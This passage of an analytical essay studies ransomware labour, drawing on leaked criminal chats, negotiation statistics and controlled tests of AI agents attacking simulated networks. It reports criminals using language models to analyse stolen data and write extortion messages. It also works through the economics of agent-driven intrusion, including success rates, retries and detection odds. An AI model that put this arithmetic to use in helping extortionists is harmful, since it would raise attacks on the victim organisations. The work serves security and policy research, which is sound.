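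Some members complained that they had nothing good to work on, although a stock of 14,700 devices should keep nine people busy for many years if each victim takes that much work. In February 2026 a member called Kunder wrote that his people were "dreaming of accesses". They already had footholds on some machines, but only with an ordinary user's permissions and no way to reach the rest of the network. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) also found members waiting for someone called Hastala to provide or choose targets.

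KELA, another threat-intelligence company, thinks Hastala was an initial access broker. In that case, the operators were waiting for access. Check Point Research thinks he was probably the group's administrator under another name, which would mean they were waiting for their manager to decide what to attack. The administrator did assign targets, usually to teams of two or three.

Choosing targets took some judgement. One member explained to another that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because stopping a utility's operations puts it under more pressure. Members also considered how likely they were to gain full control of the network and how much the data was worth.

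Whether access is scarce therefore depends on the kind of access. The Gentlemen had plenty of compromised devices, but apparently not enough networks that somebody had examined, judged worth attacking and found a way through. Much of the difference is labour. An agent that did only the final stages of an attack would leave Kunder's people waiting for networks to attack, whereas one that could sort through thousands of weak footholds might give them more work than they could handle.

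### What Conti and Black Basta paid for

Conti, by contrast, put large numbers of people on a payroll. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked its chats in February 2022, after the group sided with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) cites a message in which one manager budgeted $146,294 a month for 81 people in his part of the organisation, or about $1,800 each. They included 16 reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, and four people who gathered intelligence from public sources.

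Krebs on Security (2022) found that most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Workers complained of going days without sleep, and the group struggled to keep enough programmers, testers and administrators. Rival groups tried to poach its senior people.

Conti certainly had a staffing problem, but this is weak evidence about operators, because the people leaving were programmers and testers. They left because the work was dull and the pay was poor compared with what the leaders made. If Conti had been losing attacks for lack of them, it could probably have afforded to pay them more. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of its income and $31.2 million of its expenses.

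Conti could also find ordinary technical staff outside the criminal world by advertising on Russian job sites. It gave vague or false answers about what the company did, and recruits wondered why it paid in cryptocurrency and wouldn't tell them its name. Threatpost reports that many employees didn't know they were working for criminals, and that some left when they found out.

Skilled intruders were harder to find this way. Conti included "pentester" in some of its apparently legitimate advertisements. The word is short for penetration tester, someone who legally breaks into networks to find their weaknesses, and criminals also use it for their own operators. But in late 2021 the group also advertised openly on a criminal forum for people who could get past particular security products and deal with backups, which are among the tasks that fixed scripts handle worst.

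Estimates of Conti's labour spending differ. Gray and colleagues identified at least $21.9 million in salaries, about 70% of the expenses they traced. Threatpost reports a total of about $6 million over 13 months for pay, bonuses, tools and services. The larger figure probably includes some of the leaders' profits, since the highest earner, known as Tramp, received $1.2 million. Either way, Conti would have increased its profits more by doubling the number of successful attacks than by eliminating all its expenses, which were about 40% of its income.

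Tramp went on to lead Black Basta. In February 2025, an anonymous leaker published about 197,000 of the group's chat messages from a single year. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* distinguishes employees, who worked under Tramp's direct supervision in at least two offices, probably in or near Moscow, from independent pentesters and affiliates, who worked online. Many of the independent workers had been Tramp's associates in Conti or in earlier banking fraud. MBSD's *Behind Black Basta* (2025) describes members eating and sleeping at the office with little outside contact, apparently to prevent leaks.

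Tramp's reliance on former associates suggests that trust limits whom a ransomware group can hire. Even a capable applicant may be a police officer or may one day publish the chats. This keeps the labour pool small, and the same people move around within it. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* describes a Conti negotiator passing Tramp a question from a pentester at another group descended from Conti. Ransom-ISAC thinks, with moderate to high confidence, that The Gentlemen descends from Black Basta.

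If agents could do some of this work, a group would need to trust fewer people and would suffer less when members left. That might have helped Black Basta. SOCRadar's *Black Basta’s Internal Chats Leak* (2025) reports that the group's operations weakened because key members moved to rival groups. But the group also had low morale and quarrels among its leaders, so we can't tell how much of its decline was due to the lost labour.

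### Most of LockBit's affiliates earned nothing

The best figures on what individual affiliates achieve come from LockBit, because police took them from the group's own systems. Britain's National Crime Agency infiltrated LockBit and took over its services in February 2024. It published the results that May, when it named the group's leader. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, 194 affiliates had used LockBit up to the takeover. Of these:

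- 148 had built at least one attack, meaning that they had used LockBit's system to produce ransomware for a target
- 119 had negotiated with a victim
- about 80 had received a ransom

The other 114 had typically paid thousands of dollars to join and apparently earned nothing. LockBit had plenty of people willing to commit crimes but too few who could make money from them.

These 114 failed at different stages, and agents wouldn't help all of them equally. Forty-six never built an attack, and may have lacked access, skill or nerve. Another 29 built an attack but never negotiated, which suggests that many of them failed inside the network, although some may have encrypted victims who never replied. An agent that could do an operator's work might turn quite a few of those 75 people into functioning attackers. The remaining 39 negotiated but were never paid. Better intrusion tools would help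 them less, unless they had been attacking the wrong companies or leaving backups intact.

The individual attacks show a similar pattern. Affiliates built more than 7,000 between June 2022 and February 2024, but only about 2,110 victims entered any kind of negotiation, roughly 30% of the number of attacks built. This isn't a success rate for intrusions, because an affiliate can build an attack before getting into the network, or build several for one victim. Output also varied between affiliates. Those who built any attacks averaged about 47, but one affiliate built 127 and conducted 50 negotiations after LockBit claimed to have expelled them for attacking a children's hospital.

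The police action then removed much of LockBit's labour. By May 2024, 69 affiliates were active, and the average number of monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The National Crime Agency thought the remaining affiliates were less sophisticated, which HIPAA Journal takes to mean that many of the more capable ones had moved elsewhere. The loss of affiliates may not be the only reason attacks fell, because LockBit also lost servers, secrecy and its reputation among criminals at the same time.

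After the police action, LockBit started a recruitment programme that anyone could join for $777. In May 2025 a hacker published the database behind its affiliate system, covering December 2024 to April 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 75 users in the database. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie", five "verified" and four "pentester". At least seven of the users seem to have been affiliates before the police action. The database also contained 208 negotiation chats, but in many of them the victim never wrote anything.

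LockBit could still attract recruits, but most of them were beginners. If these beginners fail because they lack skill, agents could raise the number of victims by helping them carry out attacks that work, even without making the best operators faster. Beginners like these far outnumber experts.

### Affiliates' shares as a price

Scarce things usually rise in price. The closest thing to a price for an operator's skill is the affiliate's share of the ransom, which seems to have risen. Gray and colleagues calculated it from Bitcoin payments that were split between two wallets as soon as they arrived. The core group's most common cut was 35% in payments to Ryuk, the group that preceded Conti, and 20% in payments to Conti. Affiliates would therefore have received about 65% before 2020 and 80% afterwards. Marion puts the usual share at about 70%, and The Gentlemen now offers 90%.

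These figures come from a few groups that worked in different ways, so they don't form a smooth series, and the British agencies' figure of 55% until shortly before 2023 doesn't fit with them. Only about half of the known Conti addresses showed a split. The rest may have been used for attacks by salaried staff, in which case the core group kept everything. A high share may also reflect a large ransom, since earlier research cited by Gray and colleagues found that DarkSide varied its cut with the size of the payment.

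If the rise is real, it may mean that capable operators are scarce and groups have to bid for them. Competition between brands could also produce it, with no change in the number of operators. Police action against LockBit left affiliates looking for a new group, and a new group such as The Gentlemen needed some way to attract them. The core group's contribution had also become less valuable, because anyone could get leaked ransomware code and a famous brand had turned out to offer little protection from the police. Affiliates therefore had less reason to give up 30% of a ransom.

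Police action against LockBit can't explain Conti's 80%, which came years earlier. Competition might, because about 80 groups had opened leak sites between 2019 and the time of Gray and colleagues' study. Competition also overlaps with a shortage of affiliates as an explanation, since groups compete for affiliates only if there aren't enough good ones. But that shortage is relative to the number of ransomware brands. The effect of AI agents depends on whether there are too few operators for the number of usable accesses, and the split between affiliates and core groups is very weak evidence about that.

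Check Point Research found that members of The Gentlemen often divided the 90% affiliate share of a ransom among several people, so the percentage doesn't show what each operator earned. Three people who split 90% of a $200,000 ransom equally get $60,000 each, less than half of what a lone affiliate would get on a 70% share. Affiliates may also have to pay for access to victims' networks out of their share.

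Criminals pay less for access than for the work that follows. Good logins sell for thousands of dollars, and even the broker Volkov received only about 17% of his victims' ransoms. Operators take most of the rest, which suggests that there is plenty of access for sale but few skilled people to use it.

But access would also be cheap if most of it never led to encryption. Suppose that one access in 30 ends in encryption, as in the FortiBleed totals, and that one victim in four pays $300,000, as in the worked example. Each access would bring in $2,500 on average before the operators were paid, so a few thousand dollars is about the most a buyer could afford. Whether agents would raise that price depends on why the other 29 accesses didn't end in encryption. Cheap labour would make every access more valuable if operators never got round to those 29, but it would make little difference if the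 companies had changed their passwords or weren't worth extorting.

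## Negotiation and the handling of stolen data

Attackers earn nothing from encrypting a network until somebody persuades its owner to pay. In the worked example, a cap of 40 negotiations a month limited the gain from agents, but that figure was arbitrary. Leaked chats between criminals and victims allow a rough estimate instead, and suggest that negotiating takes much less labour than breaking into networks. Reading the stolen data properly would take far more labour, which is probably why criminals read so little of it.

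### Who talks and who pays

The 208 chats in the LockBit database leaked in May 2025 contain 4,423 messages. Three security companies counted the same records and got slightly different results. Compass Security's *LockBit Breach* (2025) found 97 chats in which the victim made contact, and 16 payments. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* counted 103 victims who negotiated, and 18 payments. Forescout merged chats from the same victim and found 116 victims whose chats went beyond LockBit's automatic greeting, and 19 payments. In all three counts, about one in six of the victims who talked paid.

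Most of the payments were small. Trellix puts the total at about $2.3 million, but one Swiss IT provider paid roughly $2 million of that, and the others averaged a little over $20,000. Compass Security found discounts of up to 80% off the first demand. Victims who paid received a decryption tool between 13 and 455 hours after first contact, with a median of 94 hours, or just under four days.

LockBit's reputation was by then damaged and many of its members were beginners, so other groups may do better. Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Analytics*, the statistics page of a site that tracks ransomware groups, covers 278 leaked negotiations by 29 groups. Victims paid in 27.7% of them, after an average discount of about half. The payment rate ranged from 36% of 75 negotiations for Akira to 6.7% of 45 for an earlier version of LockBit. The data include only chats that leaked, so they are not a random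 sample.

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, sorted 237 chats from the same site by length:

| Messages in the chat | Chats | Victim got a discount | Victim paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 45% |

Victims who intend to pay have more to discuss, and arranging a payment and getting the files back takes messages too, so the table is weak evidence that a tireless chatbot could raise the payment rate by keeping victims talking. Meurs and colleagues also studied 481 incidents from police files and an incident-response firm, and found that negotiations lasting more days were less likely to end in payment. The table is better evidence of how much effort criminals waste. If the middle of each range is typical, nearly two-thirds of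 the messages belonged to chats in which the victim never paid.

### Hours per negotiation

Nobody has published a record of how long criminals spend working on a negotiation, so this estimate uses message counts. eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics* describes a Nord Security study of 246 transcripts with more than 11,500 messages, or 47 per negotiation. The LockBit leak gives about 45 for each victim who made contact. If the criminals wrote half of these messages and spent five to ten minutes on each, including reading the victim's last message and deciding what to say, a negotiation takes them two to four hours.

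Castaño and colleagues provide a rough check on how many hours of work a negotiation takes. They split 51 LockBit chats into sessions wherever there was a gap of more than three hours, and got 148, or about three per chat. If each session lasted half an hour to an hour, a chat would take one and a half to three hours.

Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Many of the criminals' messages, such as the instructions for sending in a few files for a free test decryption, look like pasted text, which takes seconds to send. Big cases take much longer. Forescout reports that the affiliate, known as Swan, spent four days assessing the Swiss IT provider's finances before naming a price, though we can't tell how many hours of work that involved.

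Even at four hours per victim, negotiation takes a small share of an affiliate's time. With one in six negotiations ending in payment, LockBit's affiliates would have spent 12 to 24 hours in chat for each ransom they collected. The six intrusions that led to those negotiations would have taken 480 hours, assuming 80 hours each as in the worked example.

Long negotiations consist mostly of waiting. Intel 471's *Ransomware Negotiations* says talks typically last several days to a week or two, during which the victim may be consulting lawyers, restoring what it can or working out how to buy cryptocurrency. Anti-money-laundering checks delayed the Swiss provider's payment. A negotiator can talk to other victims in the meantime. If each case takes four hours of work spread over four days, one person working eight hours a day could handle eight cases at once.

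In the worked example, 40 negotiations a month would need at most one full-time person, and the group has ten. Once agents have cut the labour per intrusion to 8 hours, the group could move two operators to negotiation. The remaining eight could attempt 160 intrusions, of which 80 would succeed, and the two negotiators could handle all 80 at four hours each. The group would complete 80 attacks instead of 20 without automating negotiation. The second limit is real, but a group can raise it by reassigning a few operators.

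### "We are very busy"

Some of the LockBit chats suggest that affiliates had too much to do. A Chinese manufacturer paid $6,000 in March 2025, but the decryption tool left many files unreadable. When it asked for help, the affiliate, Iofikdis, replied that "we are very busy" and that the boss often took three to five days to respond. Forescout found that he reported seven new victims between 19 and 30 March, so he seems to have preferred finding new victims to helping one who had already paid.

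Forescout also read 20 cases closely and found five in which the victim stopped talking, didn't pay, and never had its data published. Forescout suggests that limited time or resources may be one reason. Publishing the data would have made the next threat more credible, so an affiliate who doesn't publish is either short of time or expects to gain little from that victim.

I doubt that chatting kept these people busy. Christopher, the affiliate with the most victims in Trellix's table, negotiated with 14 of them in about four months. At four hours each, that is 56 hours of work. Iofikdis had eight. They may have had other victims on other platforms, but they may also have said they were "very busy" as an excuse when they couldn't restore a victim's files.

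Negotiation is more likely to limit a group that attacks many victims at once. At this rate, if all of the thousand-plus victims of Cl0p's MOVEit attack had wanted to talk, the chats would have taken about 4,000 hours, more than two years' work for one person. A group that used agents to break into hundreds of networks at a time would have the same problem every month.

### Why most stolen data goes unread

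Stolen data matters more as criminals rely less on encryption. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a "precipitous drop" in encryption, which it attributes partly to better backups and partly to the fines and lawsuits that a leak can bring. An extortionist has to know what is in the files to make good use of the threat of fines and lawsuits.

A ransomware operator usually knows very little about the data he has stolen. A file server holds decades of documents with unhelpful names, in no useful order, alongside databases that make sense only to people who know how the company built them. The group that stole data from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk said it took 1.3 terabytes, in 700,717 files. Looking at each file for ten seconds would take one person almost 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and someone without some training in pharmacology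 would understand few of them.

Language barriers make it even harder to find damaging material in stolen data. Trellix found that China was LockBit's most frequent target in the period covered by the leak, with Taiwan third. An affiliate who can't read Chinese has little chance of noticing an embarrassing contract in a Chinese company's archive. Forescout mentions language barriers even in the negotiation chats.

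Criminals look for a few documents that they know will be useful. LockBit's affiliates quoted victims' insurance policies back to them, and when one victim claimed it had no money, the affiliate produced the victim's bank statement. An insurance policy is easy to find by keyword, but somebody has to read the files to learn which secret the victim would pay most to protect.

Some groups say they have staff to analyse stolen data. VicOne's *LockBit Ransomware Group Data Leak* infers from the chats that LockBit had dedicated data analysts, because affiliates told victims that one team was collecting the contact details of regulators and journalists and that lawyers were studying the victims' finances. But an extortionist would say that whether or not the team existed, and the claim seems inconsistent with a boss who took days to answer a message.

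### What criminals have done with AI so far

The best-documented case is FulcrumSec, a data-only extortion group active since about September 2025. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware & Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) uses the group as a main example of criminals using language models to analyse stolen data and personalise negotiations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, FulcrumSec had a model search a very large set of stolen data for people who appeared in more than one database. GuidePoint's researchers, quoted by TechCentral.ie, thought this would otherwise have taken "a substantial period of focused human attention". FulcrumSec then used the results to justify its price and refuse to lower it, in English messages also written by a model.

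*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the group, which claims 25 victims, gets in by simple means such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. In the Novo Nordisk case, the group said that a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private drug-discovery models, that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years, and that the price was $25 million. After stealing data from the technology company Avnet in October 2025, the group gave a well-known malware-research account a finished write-up of the breach that described the files' contents. It claimed to have paid for ChatGPT's summaries with an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet.

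Most of these details come from FulcrumSec, which gains from seeming to have read everything. GuidePoint's assessment is more independent, and the write-ups exist, so the group clearly produced detailed analyses. It is less clear whether the analyses brought in more money. ZeroFox cites a report from June 2026 that Novo Nordisk had paid neither FulcrumSec nor a second extortionist, who wanted $50 million.

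Other groups seem to be doing similar things. Arete (2026), an incident-response firm, says criminals "appeared to be increasingly using AI" in the first half of the year to find valuable information in stolen data. GuidePoint thinks DragonForce, a ransomware group, used language models to invent plausible threats, including an "almost certainly false" claim to have its own legal counsel. None of the 23 DragonForce negotiations on Ransomware.live ended in payment, though some may predate the group's use of AI. Uren says the group does sometimes get paid.

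The Global ransomware group offered its affiliates AI-driven negotiation in 2025. An article published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, lists this among the year's innovations in ransomware, but it says only that Global "promoted" the chatbots and gives no example of one bargaining with a victim. It also presents them as a way to attract affiliates, like the in-house legal service advertised by Qilin, another group. Global has since closed. The claim is believable because a chatbot that answers victims would be easy to build, but it shows what Global thought affiliates wanted and very little about whether the chatbots worked.

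### More victims or more from each

Uren contrasts two responses to falling payment rates. The affiliates of INC and Lynx used AI to break into more networks, while FulcrumSec tries to get more out of each theft. The labour estimates suggest that AI in the negotiation stage will mostly help attackers get more out of each theft.

Automating the chat would save a few hours per victim, but criminals already spend those hours on very small ransoms. JamesCraig, another LockBit affiliate, negotiated with 11 victims and got a single payment of $1,500. At four hours per victim, that is about $34 an hour, more than most of Conti's employees earned, not counting the time spent breaking in. Meurs and colleagues argue that attackers set a low fixed price when a victim isn't worth negotiating with, so automating negotiation should extend bargaining to some of those victims. But if criminals already haggle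 over $1,500, there can't be many such victims left among companies.

Almost no ransomware group reviews stolen data thoroughly. If a careful reading took 40 hours per victim, the 80 victims in the worked example would require 3,200 hours a month, the work of 20 people. No group in the leaked records had nearly that many people reviewing data. Using a model to do the reading therefore wouldn't free many people for other work, but it would give criminals the thorough reviews they mostly went without.

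How much attackers gain from reading stolen data depends on whether victims pay more when they know what the criminals have. In the 481 incidents, victims whose data was stolen got smaller discounts on the ransom but were not significantly more or less likely to pay. That would fit a modest rise in ransoms and no rise in the number of payers. But the incidents date from 2019 to 2023, when attackers had probably read very little of what they took, so this evidence can't settle the question.

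FulcrumSec's refusal to bargain also has a poor precedent. In the public chats, the earlier version of LockBit gave discounts in only 31% of negotiations and had one of the lowest payment rates of the larger groups, which Meurs and colleagues take as a sign of a bad strategy. Among chats of similar length, those with higher opening demands ended in payment less often. A group that knows exactly what it has stolen may be able to hold its price where LockBit couldn't, but that knowledge may also lead it to demand $25 million and get nothing.

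Better data review could also hurt victims who never pay, because a group that can quickly find the most damaging documents can publish those first or send them to journalists and customers. Dataminr describes FulcrumSec releasing internal emails and a court summons to pressure one victim.

### What still needs a person

Much of the chat follows a routine. When Castaño and colleagues grouped LockBit's messages by meaning, the largest groups included demands, discussions of price, threats, test decryptions and instructions for using the tool. A language model could write all of these, and ordinary software could run the test decryptions, in which the victim sends a few locked files and the criminals return them readable to prove they hold the key.

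Messages telling the victim to wait for the technical team to supply the decryption tool made up another of the largest groups. A chatbot can't shorten that wait unless it has access to the keys, and a ransomware gang might reasonably hesitate to grant that access, because the chatbot talks to strangers all day and the keys are the only thing the gang has to sell.

Failures after payment are harder still. Compass Security found that every LockBit victim who paid received a tool, but LockBit's managers had to step in twice. In the police and incident-response data, 119 victims paid. Three of them got no key, and eight got one that was late or didn't work properly. At that rate, about one in eleven, a group with 20 paying victims a month would have to sort out about two such cases. These cases are few but can be difficult, and neglecting them damages the trust that future ransoms depend on.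 An AI-run attack can also fail long before payment, as JadePuffer did in 2026 with a ransom demand that nobody could usefully have paid.

Data-only extortion avoids the technical work of decryption, but criminals can't prove that they have deleted every copy of the stolen data. Victims can judge a promise of deletion only by the criminals' record, so a chatbot's assurances don't make it more credible.

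Price is the decision criminals have most reason to make themselves. A professional negotiator working for the victim would soon learn how to get discounts from a chatbot that concedes too easily, and on a $2 million demand, one bad concession could cost more than a human negotiator's annual pay. Having a person approve each offer would take only minutes per case, so a group could keep control of prices and still negotiate with several times as many victims.

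Affiliates who cheat the core group might also prefer to negotiate themselves, because the group could see every deal made through its own chatbot. Forescout found two cases in which the talks seem to have moved off LockBit's platform, probably so that the affiliate could avoid paying the group its 20%.

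## How well AI agents perform intrusions in controlled tests

A clumsy threat or a missed document does the criminals little harm. Mistakes matter more when a language model tries to take over a network, because this takes many steps that depend on one another, in a network the agent has never seen. Researchers test this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practice attacks. Most of these tests start with the agent already connected to the network, which is also where an operator's work begins.

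### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, with flaws planted to allow a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, so an attacker willing to spend more could probably do better.

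A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. Earlier in May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck alone could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

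The length of the attack helps explain why the results jumped so suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. A slight improvement at single steps can therefore double the number of networks an agent takes over.

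Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it offers little reassurance about the supply of criminal labour, because it means two companies built such a model within weeks of each other.

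The 20 hours are only a quarter of the 80 hours per intrusion that the worked example assumes. The range ends when the agent controls the network, whereas a ransomware operator still has to find the valuable files, destroy the backups and deploy the encryption. An agent that always finished The Last Ones would save a group many hours, but not necessarily most of the 80.

### A network with no planted route

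AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which AISI built with SpecterOps, a US security company. The range has stronger security than earlier ones, and AISI did not plant an attack route for the agent to find. It represents a firm that does sensitive research and keeps its corporate, management and research networks separate. The agent's goal was to gain administrator control of the research network.

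GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems they met, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which fixed scripts can do.

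A mistake in the network's setup made the start easier than AISI intended. The agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, although they still had no login. This matters a lot for judging whether a model can break into a company from the internet, but less for judging whether it can do the work of a ransomware operator, which starts after that break-in. For $168, GPT-6.2 Astra got from a weak position to full control, which is roughly the step that Kunder's people at The Gentlemen had failed at.

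But all 12 of those runs were on the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can repeat its success there and much weaker evidence about how many different networks it could take over.

### Forty simulated networks and one real one

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested much weaker models on more networks. The researchers built 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines and only publicly known kinds of flaw. Agents at that time mostly wrote their own commands, and did so poorly. The best earlier system in the study carried out between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the model.

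The researchers instead built Incalmo, a system in which the model decides only what to do next, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries it out. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system succeeded on 3 with the same model. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

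Success here means getting at least one important file or machine in at least one of five trials. This standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would meet it on 83% of networks. Incalmo also does fairly well on a stricter one. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, which implies that between 75% and 88% of all its trials succeeded. However, it captured everything of value on only 9 networks, sometimes because the model stopped after getting one important file or machine.

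The models' success depended largely on the conventional software. When Singer and colleagues removed the high-level tasks and left only a list of low-level ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any of ten networks. With the high-level tasks, even small, cheap models did well.

Incalmo found nothing when it was tested on a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and ten human professionals on a university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. Incalmo got stuck while exploring, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid plan of tasks. The structure that helped it on the simulated networks therefore seems to have held it back on this one.

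Lin and colleagues' own agent, ARTEMIS, did much better. A supervising model assigns jobs to other models, up to eight at a time, and a separate module checks their findings. The professionals received $2,000 each and had about ten hours. The researchers scored all findings, from humans and agents, for difficulty and severity. The table compares both versions of ARTEMIS with the best human.

| Participant | Total score | Findings that were valid | Human competitors beaten | Cost per hour |
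|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 100% | 9 of 9 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 82% | 9 of 10 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 55% | 5 of 10 | $18 |

The second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the agent. The version that placed second, ahead of nine professionals, cost about as much per hour as a professional. Even $18 an hour was not cheap for criminals in 2025, since Conti's typical pay comes to about $11 an hour.

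ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that gave control of Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it unless it got hints. Trouble with graphical interfaces would have been a real handicap in ransomware attacks, because attackers used Remote Desktop in roughly 85% of Mandiant's cases. It may matter less now, since the Astra models took over Windows systems on Zero Energy. Working by text sometimes helped ARTEMIS, which got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

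ARTEMIS's other habit, which matters more for ransomware, was to report a weakness and move on, whereas the best professionals tended to use each one to get deeper into the network. The scoring rewarded separate findings, so this hardly lowered ARTEMIS's score, but a ransomware operator has to go deeper to reach the backups. The test therefore measured how well agents find ways in, and only indirectly how well they take over a network. The network also had few Windows machines, unlike those of most companies that ransomware groups attack.

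The software around a model can also make a large difference on a live network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that when Booz Allen set 18 models to break into such a network, only Claude Mythos finished, and that a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap. If that holds more widely, ranking models without such software understates what a competent criminal programmer could do with the weaker ones.

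### What the ransomware prototype could do

The prototype from *Ransomware 3.0* is the only one of these systems designed for extortion. Raz and colleagues ran it with two open-weight models on three kinds of machine: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each machine held ordinary files and ten sensitive ones.

Both models found nearly all the files. The smaller one identified 63% of the sensitive ones and the larger one 69%, but both did much worse on the controller, where a file can be critical without looking private. The program's encryption routine ran successfully in 85% of runs, and every run produced a usable ransom note. The larger model often refused to read the sensitive files, reading them in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The prototype continued despite these refusals, but in the run that Raz and colleagues describe in most detail,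 the ransom note wasn't personalised as a result.

Some of these results have little to do with making money. On the controller, the prototype chose to destroy the files, as its makers had intended, but a victim can't buy back destroyed files. The smaller model wrote fully correct encryption code in only one of eight cases, but a group using tested ransomware would avoid this problem.

The prototype shows that a model small enough for an attacker to run privately can sort through a computer's files and choose what to do with them. It did not attempt to take over a network, so it provides no evidence about that ability, which AISI's ranges do test.

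### The price of a failed run

An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs needs, on average, 1/p runs for each completed intrusion. A failed run costs little in computing, but it may also use up the access. This table assumes that each run costs $168, whether or not it succeeds, and that each access costs $2,000 and allows only one run.

| Success rate | Failed runs per completed intrusion | Computing per completed intrusion | Computing and access per completed intrusion |
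|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $1,680 | $21,680 |
| 30% | 2.3 | $560 | $7,227 |
| 60% | 0.7 | $280 | $3,613 |
| 90% | 0.1 | $187 | $2,409 |

Access makes up more than 90% of the total in every row. A criminal who pays for access therefore has good reason to use the most reliable agent, even if it costs several times as much to run.

Whether the agent is cheaper than a human operator depends on the operator's pay. Suppose a person succeeds with 90% of accesses and spends 80 hours on each. At Conti's $11 an hour, a completed intrusion costs about $3,200, and the agent must succeed about two-thirds of the time to match that. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for professional testers, the human cost rises to about $7,600, and the agent needs to succeed only 29% of the time. Affiliates who keep most of a large ransom earn far more than either, so an agent could replace them at an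 even lower success rate.

The calculation changes for a group that has access to more networks than it can attack. The FortiBleed team encrypted about one in 30 of the networks it apparently controlled. If the rest would have gone unused anyway, the team loses almost nothing when an agent spoils nine of them for every one it gets into, so even a poor agent adds victims.

A failed run may also alert the victim. If nobody notices, the agent can simply try again. With a 30% success rate and independent runs, it would take over 83% of networks within five tries. But suppose that each failed run has an even chance of alerting the victim, who then shuts the agent out. If d is that chance, the share of networks the agent eventually takes over is:

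- p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d))

If an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, half of its failures raise the alarm, and it retries until it gets in or is detected, it gets into 46% of the organisations. The other 54% know they have been attacked. If 90% of failures raise the alarm, the agent gets into only 32%, hardly more than the 30% it would get into with a single run.

Greater reliability therefore reduces the attacker's exposure more than it reduces cost. With d at 50%, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time alerts about 117 organisations for every 100 it takes over, while one that succeeds 90% of the time alerts about six. The more reliable agent thus gives defenders and the police very little warning or evidence before the ransom notes appear.

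Failures may also share a cause, in which case retrying helps less than the formula implies. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and there is no reason to think ten more runs would have gone much better.

In the worked example, agents succeed half the time. That rate is about right for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but too low for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Both models were tested on networks where setting off an alarm had no consequences, so their results are estimates of p with d at zero. A ransomware group would also need to know d.

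### Nobody was watching

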